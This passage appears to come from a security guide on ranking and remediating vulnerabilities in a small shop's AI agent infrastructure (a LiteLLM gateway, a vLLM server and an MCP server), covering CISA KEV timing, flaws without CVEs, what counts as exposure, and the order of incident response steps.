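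Other attacks have been faster. The one on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy came within 13 hours of GitHub's advisory. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that attackers began exploiting LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42208 within days of its publication in April. That flaw let them insert database commands through the key check. CISA listed it by 11 May, so the delay before listing isn't always long. These are only cases that somebody noticed and wrote about, so they can't show a typical time to exploitation, but they do show that three days can be too slow for a gateway.

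The shop can correct for the delay by answering "yes" to the KEV question as soon as a working attack is public, or a decoy operator or security company reports one. For Starlette, this would have cut the deadline on 1 June from 60 days to 14, or to three if the developers had also recognised that attackers could script the attack. Garrity says that VulnCheck often has evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before CISA lists a flaw. He has a product to sell, but the dates above support the general point. This rule might create too many emergencies for a large agency, but the lamp shop would apply it only to the front end and the open gateway.

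### Flaws without a CVE

CISA can list only flaws that have a CVE, and it publishes its other answers by CVE too. About one in five AI advisories has no CVE, and neither does LiteLLM's old default of making every caller an administrator. Flaws in the shop's own code will never have one. A program that applies the directive automatically will leave all of these flaws out of the ranking, and someone reading it can't tell whether something is missing because it is safe or because it has no CVE.

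The auditor can still answer the questions by hand. For example, the missing ownership check on orders is exposed, because the front end is on the internet and anyone can open an account. The attack is automatable, because a customer could write a script that asks the agent about one order number after another. The flaw gives no control over the database server, but it could disclose every order stored there, which comes close to CERT/CC's definition of "total". No scanner would have reported this flaw, but these answers give it a three-day deadline, the same as the worst findings in the gateway.

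A company has to use its own logs in place of the KEV catalog for code that only it runs. If the logs show a customer asking about dozens of other people's orders, the shop should treat the flaw as exploited and investigate. If the front end never recorded which customer caused each lookup, the developers can't rule out exploitation and should say so in the report.

A flaw can be at its most dangerous before it receives a CVE. X41 published its advisory on Starlette on 22 May with the note "CVE: To be assigned", and the public record followed four days later. The shop's work list should therefore identify each finding by its advisory or by a name the shop gives it, with the CVE as an optional field.

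### When "not exposed" is doubtful

Agents carry strangers' text, links and files to machines inside the private network, so the exposure question of whether a machine is open to strangers does not always have a clear yes-or-no answer.

Tenable takes "exposed" to mean that outsiders can reach the machine at a routable IP address, and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes the directive's rules for tagging machines in similar terms. By that test, the shop's model server isn't exposed. CERT/CC's definition is broader and covers any machine that untrusted people can access over public networks, "regardless of its physical or logical location".

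The broader reading is clearly right for the video flaw. The attack consists of a link to a file, and the front end and gateway pass customers' links to vLLM unchanged, so the firewall between the internet and the model server doesn't stop it. The Host header bypass on the same server is different, because a customer who can only send chat messages can't control that header. The model server is therefore exposed to the video flaw but probably not to the bypass, although its address is the same in both cases.

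For each flaw, the auditor should check whether anything a stranger sends can reach the affected code in a form that triggers the flaw. This is the third level of reachability, and the trust-boundary map already contains most of the information needed to check it.

For the video flaw, this gives the following results:

| How the shop judges the flaw | Exposed | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
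| By the server's address | No | Total | 60 days |
| By the route of customers' links | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| By that route, with a model that can't process video | Yes | Partial | 14 days |

The last row fits the shop best, because its customers can trigger only the memory-address leak. If the developers aren't sure which kinds of media their model accepts, they should use the three-day deadline. The 60-day deadline would be a mistake, but an automatic tool would most likely produce it, because the tool would look up the server's address.

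The audio flaw needs the same treatment. The shop's customers can't use the transcription route, but they can reach the same weakness through chat. The directive's answers would give it a 60-day deadline instead of letting it wait for the next upgrade. A shop whose support depends on the agent might prefer to fix it sooner, since one customer's file could stop the service for everyone.

Removing the routes attackers could use to reach internal servers shortens the list of urgent fixes. If the model server accepts only files that the shop has already decoded and saved again, and the web MCP server can't connect to internal addresses, more of the "not exposed" answers become true. Treating every internal server as exposed would be simpler, but it would undo much of the benefit of ranking because almost nothing could wait.

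### The order of work

The order of steps within a job also matters. Installing a new version of LiteLLM first may destroy evidence of a break-in, and issuing new keys first may give them to the intruder.

CISA's guidance for agencies, as Inside Privacy summarises it, sets out the first three days after a KEV listing that calls for a check. Within two hours, an agency works out which systems are affected. Within 24 hours, it collects evidence, starting with whatever disappears when a machine loses power, and then applies critical patches. Containment begins between six and 24 hours after the listing. Staff analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

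The lamp shop can contain the problem earlier than that, because closing the gateway's public port takes minutes and leaves the machine running. The contractor loses access for a few days, but the front end keeps working. CISA warns that containment can destroy evidence or alert the attacker, though this applies more to shutting down machines than to closing a port. Under the directive, closing the port also extends the deadline for both gateway findings from three days to 14. The shop can safely use the extra time only if nobody got in while the port was open.

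So the next step is to look for a compromise. The table doesn't demand this for the two gateway findings, since each gives only partial control, but the intrusions that Microsoft described are a good reason to do it anyway. Before restarting anything, the developers should save the gateway's memory, its container's files and its logs. Replacing a container usually deletes every file that an intruder added to it, which is convenient for cleaning up and very inconvenient for finding out what happened. They then look for:

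- shells or other unexpected programs started by the gateway
- virtual keys and administrator accounts that nobody remembers creating
- new SSH keys, scheduled tasks and startup files on the host
- connections to addresses other than the model server and the commercial provider
- logins to the gateway's database from other programs

If they find something, the shop has an incident that a patch alone won't resolve. Finding nothing is reassuring only for the period the logs cover.

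Patching comes next, starting with the gateway. If there is no fix yet, or the new release is too recent to trust, operators have to rely on the closed port and a proxy that rejects malformed Host headers until they can patch.

The developers then rebuild the container images. Upgrading a package inside a running container repairs only that copy, and the next restart will bring back the old version from the image. The rebuild should include the training image and any copies kept for emergencies. The developers should delete the old images from the registry, or at least block their use, because people tend to go back to an old image when a new one fails. After a confirmed break-in, they also need to rebuild the host machine.

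The shop should cancel a key as soon as it has evidence of theft, even if that stops the agent for an hour, but it should issue the replacement only once the gateway is running on a clean machine. If the gateway was open and vulnerable for weeks with no sign of a break-in, replacing all its secrets is still sensible, because reading an environment variable may leave no trace.

Finally, the auditor confirms that the old keys no longer work and repeats the test that revealed each flaw, on every route and every copy of the software. Checking the version number isn't enough, because a repair can miss some routes. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-54236* records that vLLM's repair of a leaked memory address was incomplete. A test of only the original route would have passed. The auditor should also try to connect to the gateway from outside the shop's network, because the contractor will ask for access again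 and somebody may reopen the port.
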